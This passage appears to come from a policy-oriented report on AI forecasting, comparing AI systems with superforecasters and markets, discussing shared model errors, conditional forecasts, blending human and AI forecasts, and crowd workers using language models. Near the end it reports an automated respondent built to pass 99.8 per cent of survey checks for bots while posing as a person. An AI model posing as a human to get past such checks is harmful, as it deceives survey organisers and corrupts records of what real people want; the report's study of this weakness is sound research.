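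Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each beat the price in a test without that correction. Dominus considers the uncorrected test fair because other people had singled out both beforehand. This reasoning is sound for the superforecasters but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out for its high score on the same benchmark.

A forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters will often agree. People saw the price too, and some superforecasters mentioned it in their reasons. But Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

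An AI system that repeats market prices adds little for a finance ministry, which can see them free online. Questions about school places or dike repairs usually have no market price, so a score earned with access to prices is a poor guide to a system's accuracy on them. The Metaculus comparison is more relevant to such questions because it hid the professionals' forecasts, although bots could still look for prices elsewhere. Its questions covered only a few months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions settled so far are also mostly short-term.

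### Do the models make the same mistakes?

Language models learn from much of the same text, and forecasting systems search the same news, so they probably share errors that averaging can't remove.

Six leading AI models forecast all 104 matches at the 2026 football World Cup before kick-off. On average, they picked the right result 63.9 per cent of the time. Always picking the bookmakers' favourite would have been equally accurate, and the models usually picked the favourite. They agreed with one another far more often than they were right, and their majority vote was no more accurate.

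Metaculus found a small gain from averaging bots' forecasts. In spring 2026 the top bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The decline came from adding weaker bots, since adding equally skilled forecasters would not make an average less accurate, even if they shared errors. An analyst should combine a few strong systems, preferably built on models from different companies, and treat agreement between them as weak confirmation. FutureSearch's 7 per cent and Preseen's 8.8 per cent, for example, may both be based on the same articles.

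AI and human forecasters can also make the same error. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the best forecasters of both kinds gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. AI did solve one. A single surprise proves little, but it fits Todd's finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress.

### Predicting what a policy would do

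AI systems that score well on ordinary questions may not do as well on conditional ones, which ask what will happen if a policy is adopted. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions and seemed not to fully grasp the concept. Experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement, and thought the systems of November 2026 were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. The institute is preparing a better test.

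Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead, as the emergency loans example showed. One remedy was to ask separately about every relevant combination of conditions, but this soon becomes too much work for people. Ten yes-or-no conditions would take 2,048 questions, which an AI system could answer for about $16,000 at $8 each. The analyst would still have to name the right conditions, and if the model is wrong about how loans affect firms, the same error could appear in all 2,048 answers.

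FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use a different tool when the condition is something they control, such as a project's funding. That tool forecasts the outcome of each option under explicit assumptions about the intervention. FutureSearch is right to separate conditions customers control from those they don't, but offering the tool doesn't show that its forecasts are accurate.

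Researchers at the institute are using the strategy game Freeciv to check such answers. Unlike a government, they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they can observe both what happened and what would have happened otherwise. The game is much simpler than the real world, but it could help them measure how far accuracy falls between ordinary, conditional and causal questions.

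Evidence from narrower tasks is more encouraging. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tested forecasts of numerical series under interventions. Leading language models were the most accurate systems it tested, even when the task required extrapolating to unseen values. It compared the language models with specialised statistical models, so it doesn't show how they would do against human experts.

Language models have also predicted the results of social experiments well. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with 476 treatment effects. They asked the model how people of various backgrounds would answer each version of a survey, and took the difference between versions as its prediction. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was just as high for experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained,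 so the model wasn't reproducing results from its training data. Like human forecasters, it tended to overestimate the effects.

These experiments mostly measured what people said after reading a short text, which is similar to what a language model learns from. Predicting how a message changes stated opinions is very different from predicting how wider river beds change flood damage. But many megastudies mostly test messages and leaflets, and for these an analyst could now use a model to help choose which designs to test.

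### When does a mixture beat either alone?

The average of a human crowd's forecast and an AI system's can be more accurate than either, if their errors differ enough. Suppose the crowd's forecasts have an error variance of 100 and the AI's 150. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the simple average has an error variance of 81. If the correlation is 0.8, the variance is 111, which is worse than the crowd alone. The average beats the crowd only when the correlation is below about 0.61. When the crowd and the AI are equally accurate, as they now roughly are on short-term questions, any correlation below 1 makes the average better.

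Combining human and machine forecasts has had some success. Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast, which improved the models' accuracy by 17 to 28 per cent. Averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better still. In 2025, the developers of AIA Forecaster found that their system was less accurate than prices in busy prediction markets, but that combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone.

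*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) is less optimistic. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the models it studied added almost no information to the market price, and newer models did no better, while superforecasters added far more. Both findings come from companies in the forecasting business. They may both be right, because a system that does its own research is more likely to find something the market has missed than a model that is given mainly the price.

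People can also consult an AI system before they forecast. In an experiment with 991 people, those who used an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those given a weaker model that offered no forecasts. This shows that the assistant helped people, but it doesn't show that they forecast better than the assistant would have alone. Consulting an AI also makes people's errors more like the AI's. An analyst who plans to average human and AI forecasts should therefore collect the human ones first, then show everyone the AI's reasons in the discussion round.

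Better evidence may come from political forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI systems side by side. Once enough of the events are settled, researchers can test combinations of the forecasts against the outcomes. They will have to allow for differences in timing, because one AI system made its forecasts on 16 June and the experts had until 27 July.

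### When the crowd uses AI

An analyst who pays for human judgement may already be getting an AI's. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues paid online workers to summarise texts and estimated that about 30 per cent used a language model. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved the rate. But summaries by workers asked not to use AI left out more of the essential information. These rates are three years old, and models have since become better and more widely used.

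The AI-written summaries were good but very similar, and such similarity reduces the benefit of averaging a crowd's judgements. Suppose 100 workers each estimate a quantity with an error variance of 100. If their errors are independent, the average has a variance of 1. If 30 of them paste in the same answer from an AI model, the variance is 9.7, even if that answer is as accurate as anyone else's. An average of about ten independent estimates would be equally precise.

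This may not matter much for coding documents. If a model can sort manifesto sentences as well as workers can, the analyst can run it directly and have experts check a sample. Hidden test questions, like those Benoit and colleagues used, would still catch bad coding by workers or a model.

The checks researchers use to detect inattentive people and bots in surveys would not reliably catch an AI system posing as a person. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an automated respondent that passed 99.8 per cent of them. The checks look for careless answers, which a good model rarely gives. Organisers can get more protection by recruiting people whose identity they have confirmed, or by interviewing people in person, but they lose much of the speed and low cost that made online crowds attractive. Even a person with a confirmed identity can paste a model's answer into an online survey.

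### What people would choose

A false respondent does more harm in a survey about values than in a forecasting contest. A ministry should use the best estimate of flood damage regardless of who or what produced it, but a survey about the future of a polder is meant to record what the people who will live with the result want.

An AI system can predict how people would answer a survey, and a real survey could test the prediction. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues compared ChatGPT's simulated answers with those of real Americans who had rated their feelings towards various groups. The averages were close, but the simulated answers varied less than the real ones. A planner who relied on them could underestimate how strongly a minority objected. Newer models may do better. Simulation could also be a cheap way to find confusing wording before a survey goes out.

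In the Dutch lockdown consultation, participants weighed the effects of relaxing restrictions for themselves, some may have changed their minds in the process, and all of them had a say. Even a perfect prediction of their answers would not have provided this. A model could have supplied the estimates of hospital admissions that participants were shown, with a range for each, but it had no standing to decide how many extra patients were worth accepting to reopen the restaurants.
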